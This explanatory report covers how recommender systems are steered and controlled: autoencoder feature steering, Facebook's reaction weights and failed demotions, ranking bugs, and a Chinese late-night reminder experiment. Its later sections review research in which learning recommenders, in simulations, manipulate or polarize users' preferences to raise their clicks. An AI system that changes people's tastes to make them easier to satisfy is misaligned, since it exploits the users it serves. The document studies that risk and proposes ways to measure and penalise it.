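In this formula, ā is the user's list of activations, scaled to add up to 1, e_j is a list with a 1 for feature j and zeros elsewhere, and α sets the strength. For a fan of classic Hollywood films and musicals, boosting the "love story" feature with α = 0.15 promoted *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*. Across ELSA's users, α = 0.1 added more films with the chosen tag while keeping the lists relevant. Much of the loss in accuracy here comes from the autoencoder itself. The reconstruction kept 94 per cent of ELSA's NDCG with 32 active features and 87 per cent with eight. The steering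 tests used 16, so the loss before any steering was probably between 6 and 13 per cent.

The same method worked badly on MultVAE. Many tags shared the same most representative feature, and boosting it did not make the model recommend the intended films. Choosing the feature most specific to a tag helped somewhat, but the results were still worse than ELSA's.

**Popularity.** Ahmadov and Mansoury lowered popularity features and raised those for obscure items, in proportion to each feature's d and its usual spread. They allowed NDCG to fall by at most 10 per cent and counted how many items appeared in at least five users' top-ten lists. On the film data, 57 per cent of the catalogue did, compared with 48 per cent when they applied changes of the same size to randomly chosen features, so the choice of features mattered. On restaurant data from Yelp, the gap was about two percentage points, and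 random features did slightly better than those selected by the strictest rule.

**Women's and men's fashion.** *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* reports much weaker control. Six of its features, 12 per cent of the total, were for women's clothing. Raising their activations by 50 per cent increased the share of women's products from 53 to 54 per cent, and halving them reduced it to 52. Each one-point change is half a product in a list of 50. The test covered 50 users and did not measure accuracy after steering, though the lists kept about 97 per cent of their original items. A loss of accuracy would have been hard to detect anyway, because only about one in 800 of the reconstructed recommender's top-ten recommendations was right.

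### Concept vectors and attribution

A company that already has labelled examples may not need an autoencoder. To build a concept activation vector, researchers record a model's internal values for examples with and without the concept, train a linear classifier to tell them apart, and take the direction that separates them. They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the embedding. Klenitskiy and colleagues tried a close equivalent, a linear probe, using the genre labels. The probe matched the genres better than the autoencoder's features did, with an average correlation of 0.7 against 0.44. Steering with the two methods was about equally effective, although the probe did better for children's films and the autoencoder for westerns. However, the autoencoder can also find patterns that nobody thought to label, such as the anime feature.

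Feature attribution starts from the inputs and has a clear industrial use in choosing which ones to keep. *FairFS* (2026) describes an advertising platform with over a hundred million users that ranked its click model's inputs by estimated importance and dropped 23 per cent of them, without having to know what the model did with the rest. In a week-long live test, revenue per thousand ads rose 1.35 per cent and response time fell by a fifth.

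Attribution is a less dependable way to explain a model, because the answer varies with the method. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applied two attribution methods to the same transformers and compared the six inputs that each ranked highest. The two lists had between two and five inputs in common, depending on the run, and the methods often ranked the rest in a different order.

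### Why a plausible explanation can be wrong

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the recommendation, but most readers can only judge whether it sounds right. Suppose the blockbuster in the film example is a comedy, and the user has watched several popular comedies. "Because you like comedies" would sound right to almost anyone, but the model ranked the film first because of the popularity activation. A language model asked to explain the choice from the viewing history and the film's description would probably give the same wrong reason, since neither includes the activation.

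Language models also write many of the feature labels. Arviv and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the items with the highest activations and asked for a common theme, and *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* used Claude Opus 4.5 in a similar way. The language model can base a label only on the information it is given. Kozaczuk and colleagues found features that tracked how much people watched rather than what they liked, and had to relabel them. Without that correction, a language model given film titles could easily have described heavy viewers as fans of some genre.

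The scores given to feature labels can also be unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested automatic scoring on features from language models. Under three of the scoring methods, the ten or twenty features rated most interpretable on one random sample of text overlapped with the top features on another sample no more than expected by chance. An average over many features may be more reliable, but a company that wants to steer a model has to choose particular features.

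Changing a feature and measuring the result tests an explanation better than reading the feature's label. If lowering the comedy feature leaves the blockbuster in first place and lowering popularity moves it down, the comedy explanation is wrong. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), which studies a video model, separates methods that only observe a network's internals from those that change them and measure the result. The distinction matters for recommenders too. By one of Spišák and colleagues' measures, tags and features matched each other more narrowly in MultVAE than in ELSA, yet MultVAE was the model they could not steer well.

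Steering can also mislead. Klenitskiy and colleagues made all of one user's recommendations science fiction by setting the feature to 5, higher than most of its values in the real data. This shows that the feature can control the ranking, but it may rarely affect the ranking at ordinary values. Lowering a feature that is already active for a user gives better evidence of what produced that user's list. Even then, some of what determined the ranking may lie in the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which remains unexplained. Arviv and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training their autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predicted scores as well as its embeddings.

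Another approach is to build the recommender so that its scores come from readable parts. In *The Vocabulary Is Already Here*, Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe each product using features from an autoencoder that others had already trained on a language model. A transformer then uses the user's history to predict which features the next product will have and how strong they will be. The difference between two products' scores can be divided among named features such as "red". This division is faithful to the score, provided the names are accurate, but it doesn't explain why the transformer predicted "red" from the user's history.

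### How far this is from a working feed

None of the four steering papers tested steering on live users or on a model as large as those that large platforms run. The transformers they tested had two or three layers. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes a production system with a billion parameters, not counting its embedding layers, trained on trillions of recorded actions. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users, combines 12,000 past actions with 3,000 candidates in each request and aims to respond within 25 milliseconds, according to *SOLAR* (2026).

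Speed is probably not the main obstacle. An autoencoder adds only a few matrix multiplications, and Ahmadov and Mansoury found that steering took less time than the established re-ranking methods they compared it with. I am less certain that features found in a small film recommender have equivalents in a model trained on every kind of post, or that changing those equivalents would have effects as limited as those in the tests.

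Companies have used sparse representations in live systems, but for purposes other than reading or steering the model. In *The Future is Sparse*, Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025) describe an autoencoder that the recommendation company Recombee developed to save memory. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) mentions an online evaluation of such compression in a recommender with around 100 million items. *SA-RSQ* (2026) reports that a food-delivery platform got 2.5 per cent more clicks per ad shown when it tried sparse descriptions of its content on 10 per cent of its advertising traffic for a week. That figure comes from the best of several configurations, and the platform withheld the data needed to judge its significance. None of this establishes whether anyone at these companies could read the features or steer with them.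 In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about interpretability research as a whole, and propose judging it by the decisions it makes possible.

Recombee's later work may offer a more practical route. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026) made the embeddings sparse while training the recommender instead of adding an autoencoder afterwards. On a dataset of book ratings, with 256 bytes per book, their model scored 0.483 on NDCG, compared with 0.420 with a separate autoencoder and 0.489 for the uncompressed model. The active entries corresponded to groups of books such as detective fiction and children's classics. A company could get readable groups with almost no loss of accuracy, at least in a linear model. The researchers judged the groups by inspection, on this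 dataset only, and haven't yet tried the method on transformers.

Platforms retrain their models often, and a feature is of little use for control if it disappears or changes meaning each time. There is little evidence on how stable features are. When Kozaczuk and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the same artificial embeddings, each recovered at least 97 per cent of the modes. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that their average genre correlation varied between runs, and averaged five runs for each setting. Changing the recommender has larger effects. Arviv and colleagues found a feature for action films in only one of their two recommenders, although both had learned from the same ratings. None of the steering papers followed a feature through successive versions of one recommender, so a platform would at least have to repeat the matching after each retraining.

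The concepts in these tests were also relatively easy ones. Genre, decade and popularity all affect what people choose next, so a model that predicts choices has to represent them in some form. Whether people later regret a choice may not affect their next one at all, and the data often leave it out. Spišák and colleagues kept only ratings of four stars or more, while Arviv and colleagues counted every rated film as a success, including those with one star. Among the tags Spišák and colleagues studied, "Quentin Tarantino" had one of the most distinctive patterns of features in all three of their autoencoders, while "boring" had the least distinctive pattern in two.

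Some private facts are reflected in behaviour. Kozaczuk and colleagues built embeddings from the Amazon purchases of about 5,000 Americans who had also answered a survey about life events. They searched the features for new parents and for people who had moved house. These events were on average 5.3 times as common among the users the search ranked highest as among everyone. The result is encouraging for anyone looking for regret, but the method raises a privacy concern because it makes sensitive facts easier to extract from embeddings. Kozaczuk and colleagues note that a company could also use the named features to find and remove such information.

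Regret might be detectable in the same way if it changes what people do afterwards, for example by leading them to cut their sessions short or mute an author. None of these papers tried the direct test, which would be to ask users which items they regretted, train a linear probe on the answers, and check its predictions on people who were not in the training data.

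## Why weights and demotions can miss their target

Platforms control their feeds mostly through adjustments outside the learned model, which engineers can make without knowing what any embedding means. Engineers can change a weight in the value formula, raise or lower the scores of certain posts, or exclude posts altogether.

| Lever | What it acts on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | The value of one predicted action, on every post | The same action can mean approval on one post and disgust on another |
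| Demotion | The score of a post that a rule or classifier has flagged | The classifier misses the post, or the cut is too small to change its place |
| Boost | The score of a favoured kind of post | It also lifts the bad posts of that kind, and can outweigh a demotion |
| Eligibility filter | Whether a post can appear at all | A harmful post gets through without a label, or a harmless one disappears |
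| Cap | The highest value a weight or score can take | If it is too high it does nothing, and if it is too low good posts all score the same |

Only a filter directly determines whether a post appears. The other controls, including weights and demotions, change a post's score, and its position then depends on which other posts are competing for the same viewer. A company can therefore make the change it planned and still not get the feed it wanted.

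### Facebook's angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces what happened next, using internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed.

By 2017, people were posting and talking to each other less on Facebook. To reverse this, the company counted each of the five emoji reactions as five likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes more effort than a like and shows a stronger response. In public it said only that reactions counted a little more than likes. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Reactions were also ambiguous. Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged users to choose "angry" for things they disliked, although this would make Facebook show similar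 posts more often.

Facebook lowered the value to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. That April, the company introduced a demotion for posts that attracted disproportionate anger, but it isn't clear from the documents where the demotion applied or what it achieved. Staff then proposed reducing several reactions to the value of a like or to zero. The company dropped a plan to do this worldwide at the last minute, because it did not want to treat one emotion differently from another. Some employees also thought angry posts might be essential to protests against corrupt governments, which was a serious argument against the reduction.

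In 2020, further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, and in September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large these effects were. Facebook was also adjusting other signals, and it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each, so the change to the angry weight may not explain all of the improvement.

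The Post's headline led many readers to think that Facebook had singled out anger for a reward. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five reactions had the same weight. The Post's article said so at the start, but this was easy to miss. Techdirt also writes that the 2018 cut applied only to "angry", whereas Merrill and Oremus say it applied to every reaction. Merrill and Oremus are the better source on this point because they worked from the documents, while Techdirt was rewriting their article.

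Reason (2021) added that people used "love" about 25 times as often as "angry", with 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million. At five points a click, love would earn 55 billion points and anger about 2 billion. But a feed ranks posts against each other, so it matters which posts get the angry reactions. Suppose an accurate news story has a predicted 0.20 chance of a like and no chance of an angry reaction, while a misleading one has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of an angry reaction. If "angry" counts as five likes, the misleading story scores 0.30 and ranks above the accurate one, which scores 0.20. If "angry" counts for nothing, the misleading story scores 0.10 and ranks below it. Techdirt is right that Facebook didn't set out to reward anger, but the uniform weight could still favour posts that made people angry.

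Setting the weight to zero also left other ways for anger to raise a post's ranking. A furious reader could still reply, and a reply had counted for up to 30 likes.

### Halving a billion

Facebook relied on demotions to hold back posts it considered harmful but did not delete. In 2019 a data scientist there found that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. A demotion could halve a post's score, which was enough for most posts but useless for those few. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," referring to demotions of political and social content.

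Suppose a viewer reads the first 50 posts in the feed, and a post needs 250 points to be among them. Halving a score of 300 leaves 150, which is too low, but a post with a billion points would keep 500 million and stay at the top. Even a 90 per cent cut would leave it with 100 million, and Facebook would have to halve the score 22 times to get it below 250. The demotion therefore failed on the posts with the highest scores.

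Merrill and Oremus do not explain how a score reached a billion. A weighted sum of probabilities can't exceed the total of its positive weights, because no probability is greater than 1. Facebook's formula probably also contained raw counts, or boosts that multiplied each other.

A cap could have repaired the demotion, but only at the right level and at the right point in the calculation:

| Rule | Post scoring 300, in 40th place | Post scoring a billion, in first place |
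|---|---|---|
| Halve the score | 150, buried | 500 million, still first |
| Cap at 1,000, then halve | 150, buried | 500, still visible |
| Cap at 400, then halve | 150, buried | 200, buried |
| Halve, then cap at 400 | 150, buried | 400, still visible |
| Move down 200 places | 240th, buried | 201st, buried |

For the demotion to work, the cap multiplied by the share of the score that remains must be less than 250. With halving, the cap has to be below 500, while with a 90 per cent cut it could be almost 2,500. But a cap as low as 400 gives the same score to every post that would have scored higher, so the feed can no longer rank a close friend's wedding above a mildly funny video. A viewer with few strong candidates might also see any post that scores at least 150, in which case the capped and halved post, at 200, would still appear.

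A penalty based on rank works however high a post's score is, but its effect depends on the number of other posts. If the viewer has only 60 candidates, moving a post down 200 places just puts it last, where a slightly more patient viewer will find it. If Facebook had flagged nearly all of the candidates, the flagged posts would mostly keep their order and fill the feed unless a filter removed them.

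A demotion that halves a post's score moves the post up if the score is negative, because half of −100 is −50. X avoids this by lifting negative totals above zero before applying demotions.

Boosts can also make demotions ineffective. Facebook gave live video a weight of up to 600 to encourage people to stream it. According to an internal document, this helped cause "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos". A demotion that halved such a video's score would still leave it with the equivalent of a 300-fold boost. Facebook capped the weight at 60 immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

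### When the software fails

Even a well-designed demotion rule fails if the software stops applying it. In 2021 and 2022, a fault at Facebook spread misinformation that the feed should have demoted. According to the internal report that The Verge obtained, the feed also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. It did not stop Facebook from deleting posts that broke its rules.

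The report called the episode a "massive ranking failure" and said that up to half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential risks. According to The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), a Meta spokesman replied that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug. The company acknowledged only small, temporary increases in its internal metrics on five occasions. Both accounts could be accurate, because even if demotions were unreliable across half of all views, most of those views may have contained nothing that needed demoting.

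On February 26, 2025, Instagram users began reporting videos of gore and violence in Reels, the app's feed of short videos. Some of these users had set the filter for sensitive content to its strictest level, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025), and some of the videos had millions of views. Meta said the next day that it had fixed an error but did not disclose the cause or the scale. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* reports that the videos carried a "sensitive content" label. Meta had therefore apparently already identified them, which suggests that the fault lay in how the feed used the labels. The fix did not end the wider problem, as a later CBS News investigation identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted real violence as short meme videos between February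 and April 2025.

Two less harmful cases from 2026 show how hard it is for users to tell such faults from real popularity. From August, Instagram users complained that the app kept suggesting "Higher", a 1999 song by the rock band Creed, for whatever they posted, including a picture of a Caesar salad. Some suspected that the band was paying for this. CNN's *Instagram is sorry it gave users too much Creed* (2026) reports that Instagram said in October that the song was "being recommended to more people than intended" and that it was still investigating. Users had similar suspicions about a Soulja Boy song, but Instagram said that one really was popular.

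X found in July that its ranking was missing the data about which users follow each other. Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, said this had made friends appear less often in people's replies, which had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". X added a boost for posts between mutual followers. Hutchinson (2026) remarked in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that such a basic signal should never have needed restoring. Bier did not say how the data had gone missing. It may have been lost when X removed the hand-engineered features in the January rebuild.

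Platforms could catch some of these faults by checking posts' positions in the feed as well as their scores. An engineer could regularly rank a sample of flagged posts with the demotion on and off, and count how many places each one fell. This check would have exposed the problem with Facebook's billion-point posts, whose scores fell by half as intended while their positions hardly changed. It would also reveal a demotion that had stopped running, but it would miss posts that no classifier had flagged.

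### Where blunt changes work

Facebook's reduction of news is strong evidence that a platform can make a whole category of content less visible. In February 2021 the company announced tests of a feed with less news and political content. It had applied the change worldwide by July 2022, made further cuts in April 2023, and ended the policy in January 2025. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues tracked 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations through this period in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). They could not observe views, so they used reactions as a proxy.

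A typical news post received about 2,400 reactions in the year to March 2021 and about 520 between June 2023 and April 2024, a fall of 78 per cent. The fall looks larger because the first year included the 2020 election. Measured from the period before that year, when the average was about 1,550, the fall is two-thirds. After the policy ended, the average rose from 633 to 1,193.

To separate the policy from general changes on Facebook, the researchers compared news outlets with 21 pages run by restaurants, shops, sports leagues and entertainment companies:

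effect = (news after ÷ news before) ÷ (other pages after ÷ other pages before)

If reactions to news fell to 0.6 of their earlier level while reactions to the other pages rose to 1.2, the effect would be 0.5, meaning that news got half the reactions it would have had if it had followed the other pages' trend. Two drops in reactions to news, beginning in spring 2022 and summer 2023, were significantly larger than any change on the other pages. The news outlets had not posted less, and traffic to a group of their websites stayed fairly stable.

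This evidence is observational, and the dates match only roughly. The first drop began an estimated six weeks before Meta announced that it was extending the policy to more users. The comparison may also overstate the effect, because other posts fill the space that news leaves. Reactions to the other pages rose by 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, and the policy may have caused some of that rise. Even so, the size of the fall and the rebound when Meta reversed the policy strongly suggest that it had a substantial effect.

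However, the policy was imprecise. Low-quality outlets lost the most engagement, but high-quality ones also lost a great deal, until posts from both received similarly few reactions. When Meta lifted the restrictions, only low- and medium-quality outlets recovered.

Facebook's own staff had reasons to prefer blunt measures in emergencies. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for countries at risk of violence, proposed testing three changes that ignore what a post says:

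- slowing down posts that are spreading quickly from one reshare to the next
- demoting reshares of reshares
- removing from the ranking a prediction of how much further sharing a post would cause

The team argued that these changes would reach harmful posts that fact-checkers and classifiers missed, and would be easier to defend because nobody had to judge individual posts. If a classifier finds 30 per cent of inflammatory posts, even a perfect demotion can't affect the other 70 per cent. A limit on reshares can, but it also affects appeals for missing children and everything else that people pass on. The team planned to test the changes for a month on 3 per cent of users in most of the highest-risk countries, with another 1 per cent as a control group. An employee commented that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, but gave no figures.

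The most dependable changes are large ones aimed at something software can identify without interpreting content, such as a known news page or a reshare of a reshare. Removing a term from the formula is also fairly dependable, because it works whatever the range of the scores, though other signals may still favour the same posts. Proportional demotions are reliable only if the company has checked the range of scores and can find the posts it wants to demote. New weights on ambiguous actions are the least predictable, because a company may learn what users meant by a click only after rewarding it, as Facebook did with the angry reaction.

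## How recommenders learn from the effects of their own changes

A platform that changes a weight, a boost or a demotion also changes the data its models learn from, because the next model trains on people's responses to the altered feed. This feedback loop can preserve a mistake for a long time. If a model underestimates someone's interest in gardening, it shows that person few gardening videos, so the log contains little evidence of their interest and the estimate stays low. A temporary boost to gardening videos can correct the estimate by producing responses that the ordinary feed would not have collected. The model can keep using those responses after the boost ends.

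### A campaign to send people to bed

A campaign against late-night viewing on one of China's largest short-video platforms increased it instead, as Luo, Yao and Zhang found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). Twenty-eight celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips for a random 10 per cent of its users:

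score = usual score + b

The bonus b made a reminder more likely to appear, but it applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and only until the user had received one. Each person therefore got at most one boosted clip, on an app that serves the average user about 400 videos a day.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, 18.5 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2.3 per cent of the control group. The treatment group used the app 14.75 per cent more between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18 per cent more overall. These averages include many people who never received a reminder. If the whole difference came from the 16 per cent or so who received one only because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93 per cent. This is a surprisingly large effect for a clip of under thirty seconds, and the exact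 figure needs support from a second experiment.

The effect outlasted the boost, with a weekly gap in late-night use of 13.8 per cent during the campaign, 6.9 per cent the week after, and still 3.6 per cent in the eighth week. The gap in overall use fell to about 1 per cent and was undetectable from the seventh week. The only sign of the intended effect was among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign. Their late-night use was about 2 per cent lower in the treatment group, but this difference was only marginally significant.

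### Why the reminders may have backfired

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. In their model, θ is the share of such content that would suit a user best. The platform's estimate of it, m₀, is also the share it shows. New evidence moves the estimate, on average, to

m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is more informative. Because retraining and revising a feed is costly, the platform acts on the new estimate only if it has moved by more than some threshold.

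Suppose 6 per cent would suit a user best, the platform shows 2 per cent, and the threshold is one percentage point. Routine behaviour, with ω = 0.1, moves the estimate by 0.4 points, which is below the threshold, so the feed doesn't change. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 2 points, and the user gets 4 per cent from then on, without any boost. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration.

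Several results fit this account. The campaign didn't affect people who never opened the app at night, or the viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't choose. Of the 38 categories in treated users' feeds, those that gained the most tended to be ones that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. The share of games rose by 3.9 per cent of its previous level and the share of books fell by 2.4 per cent, and both changes lasted through the following eight weeks.

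The clips might simply have worked as advertising for celebrity content. To examine this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play

If the clips had advertised celebrities, the second part should have risen most in categories close to celebrity content. It rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrities, although the changes in what the platform recommended did depend on how close a category was to celebrity content. This is evidence against advertising as the main cause. The effect also persisted, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain it.

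The evidence for forced exploration is still indirect, because Luo and colleagues could not see the model's estimates. They expected the largest changes in the feeds of people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the platform had most left to learn about them. The measured changes fitted that pattern, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Celebrity content's share of the feed also rose only from 2.03 to about 2.06 per cent during the campaign, which at 400 videos a day is one extra celebrity video every eight days. Luo and colleagues infer that the model must also have become better at choosing videos within each category, but one boosted clip per person seems too little evidence for the model to have learned this.

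Staying up later may also have been partly what changed people's feeds, since people awake at 3 a.m. may watch more games and less news than they do at breakfast. Habit could then have kept them up after the campaign. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed, but that doesn't rule out a new habit of late nights with its own mix of videos.

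A direct test would exclude the campaign responses of a random half of the treated users from the training data. If forced exploration is the cause, the after-effects should be much weaker in that half. Some might remain, because all users share parts of the model. For the same reason, the original control group may have picked up some of the effect, which would make the measured differences too small.

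Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign raised use, whatever the mechanism. But it was one campaign on one platform, and nobody measured sleep, mood or satisfaction. The treated users may have found videos they liked better, gone to work tired, or both.

### How a system can gain by changing its users

In Luo and colleagues' account, the model's estimate moved towards tastes people already had. A recommender could also do better by changing those tastes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that algorithms built to maximise clicks do this, because it is easier to find things that predictable users will click on. The 2021 blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* calls this claim "pretty bold and surprising".

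The logic is sound, at least in theory. In an invented example, a user wants music on half of all days and sport on the other half, and the system cannot tell which day is which. Whether it shows music or sport, the chance of a click is 0.5. A political video has only a 0.4 chance at first, but after seeing one, the user wants politics nearly every day, and the chance of a click on a political video rises to 0.9.

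| Plan | Expected clicks, day 1 | Expected clicks, day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, then music | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Politics, then politics | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Suppose a music video has a 0.5 chance of a click on each of two days. A political video has a 0.4 chance on the first day, but showing it makes the user more predictable and raises its chance to 0.9 on the second. A system that counts only the current day's clicks shows music both times, while a system that plans for both days shows politics and gains 0.3 clicks on average. If a click tomorrow counts γ times as much as a click today, politics is the better choice when 0.4 + 0.9γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true for any γ above 0.25. Training favours whichever sequence gets more clicks, so the system can learn this strategy without any concept of persuasion. A system without foresight can cause the same change by accident. For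 example, if the political video started with a 0.6 chance of a click, such a system would show it on the first day because it was already the best choice.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a planning system this kind of opportunity in a simulation. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to teach a system to maximise its total reward over many steps. The system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed, based loosely on research into polarization, that seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users keener on their own side.

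With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which few of them clicked, and spent the second half collecting clicks on left-wing ones. With right-wing users it did the reverse. A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third, and then stuck with the most successful source, got about as many clicks. The manipulation therefore gained little, but the system still learned it in repeated training runs. The simulation shows that a learner can find such a strategy when one exists, but not how often one exists with real users.

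### Incentives that training hides or reveals

A company can train a system on immediate clicks alone and still end up rewarding long-term influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. They tested whether changing the training method could make learners act on such an incentive. In one test, a learner could give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. Learners that counted only the present reward almost never did so. They then trained many such learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Under this selection, learners in large groups often gave up the half point, although each still learned only from its immediate reward.

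In a toy news recommender, the same selection made predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection increased it. They also moved the learners between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

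Companies do something similar when they run several versions of a feed for a few weeks and keep the one with the best figures. X's published formula counts only predicted responses to each post, so the ranker gets no direct reward for changing users' later tastes. But if X chose the formula's weights by their effect on use over months, it could still favour weights that change tastes.

Making every stage short-sighted would not solve the problem either, because a short horizon prevents some harms and causes others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two cases. In the first, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 points at the first step, because he dislikes them, and +100 at every later step, because he has come to believe them. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so a system gains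 by converting him only if it looks at least three steps ahead. In the second, clickbait scores higher at first but erodes the user's trust, so only a system that looks further ahead will avoid it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Measuring a change in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that companies predict how a recommender will change users' preferences before they release it. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a new system. It scores the new system's recommendations against three sets of preferences: the ones users end up with, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed with a random feed, which stands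 in for "natural" change. Training on the sum of the three scores penalises a system that succeeds only by changing users' preferences.

They tested this on simulated users who behaved more predictably if they had certain tastes:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
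| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised planner got the most engagement by changing users' tastes to ones their earlier selves would have got nothing from. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent, which a company would certainly notice. The penalised system's engagement was only 8 per cent below the short-sighted system's. The method worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of on the simulated users. However, the penalised system was trained to score well in the last two columns, so its good scores there do not establish that anyone would be better off.

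### Which changes are acceptable

People also change their preferences for good reasons. Someone who takes up chess after watching a good video hasn't necessarily been manipulated, and a feed that held everyone to last year's interests would be a poor feed. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often preferable, because it lets people change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

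The random-feed baseline is open to dispute too. A random feed is still a feed, and it influences people in its own way. Even a perfect forecast of life without the recommender would include the influence of friends, advertising and other apps, and might describe a course that the user would regret. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in every one. Five of them show the range:

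| Preferences used to judge the system | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| Those the user had at the start | Can hold the user to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the user has at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves the user content |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user do better than that |
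| All the preferences the user could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Requiring variety avoids some of these judgments. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a user who picks one item from each menu, with probabilities that depend on their past picks. The recommender must keep the overall mix of choices varied. Agarwal and Brown prove that it can learn to do nearly as well as the best sufficiently varied mix that is always within its reach, provided that every item always has some chance of being picked and the user's behaviour follows fairly regular patterns. No algorithm can guarantee matching the best fixed plan of any kind, partly because some plans require an early commitment that the recommender cannot undo. Variety can therefore help the platform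 as well as the user, at least in this idealised setting.

There is little evidence that deployed recommenders change people's preferences in order to gain from it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. An analysis of more than 50,000 Amazon users, republished by HackerNoon, found that users' preferences had become harder to change over time, by the measure it used. But the method of calculating this measure biased the sample, so the result may not apply to Amazon's customers in general.

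Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits its influence on users' preferences if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected preferences. A feed full of extreme videos is not enough to show this, because such videos may also get the most clicks on the first day, before recommendations have changed anyone's preferences. Researchers can simulate a world without this influence, but a platform cannot switch off its influence on real people, so it would have to estimate what its recommender would have learned without it.

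## Controls offered to users

Platforms infer what people want mostly from their behaviour, which rarely reveals why they clicked. User controls let people say what they want directly, with options ranging from a button under a post to a choice between feeds. A control's effect depends on where it enters the pipeline. For example, a control that changes only the scores can't bring in a post that retrieval missed.

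| Control | Example | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | "Show less" on Facebook | The scores of similar posts, and the history the model learns from |
| Topic setting | TikTok's "see more" and "see less" sliders | Probably the score |
| Keyword filter | Instagram's "Hidden Words" | The eligibility filter |
| Reset | Instagram's fresh start for recommendations | The history behind retrieval and ranking |
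| Choice of feed | Newest posts first, from followed accounts only | Replaces retrieval and ranking |
| Sliders on the ranking | MySky on Bluesky | The sources, the value formula and the rules after it |
| Plain-language instruction | Facebook since October 2026 | Retrieval, the score or both, depending on the design |

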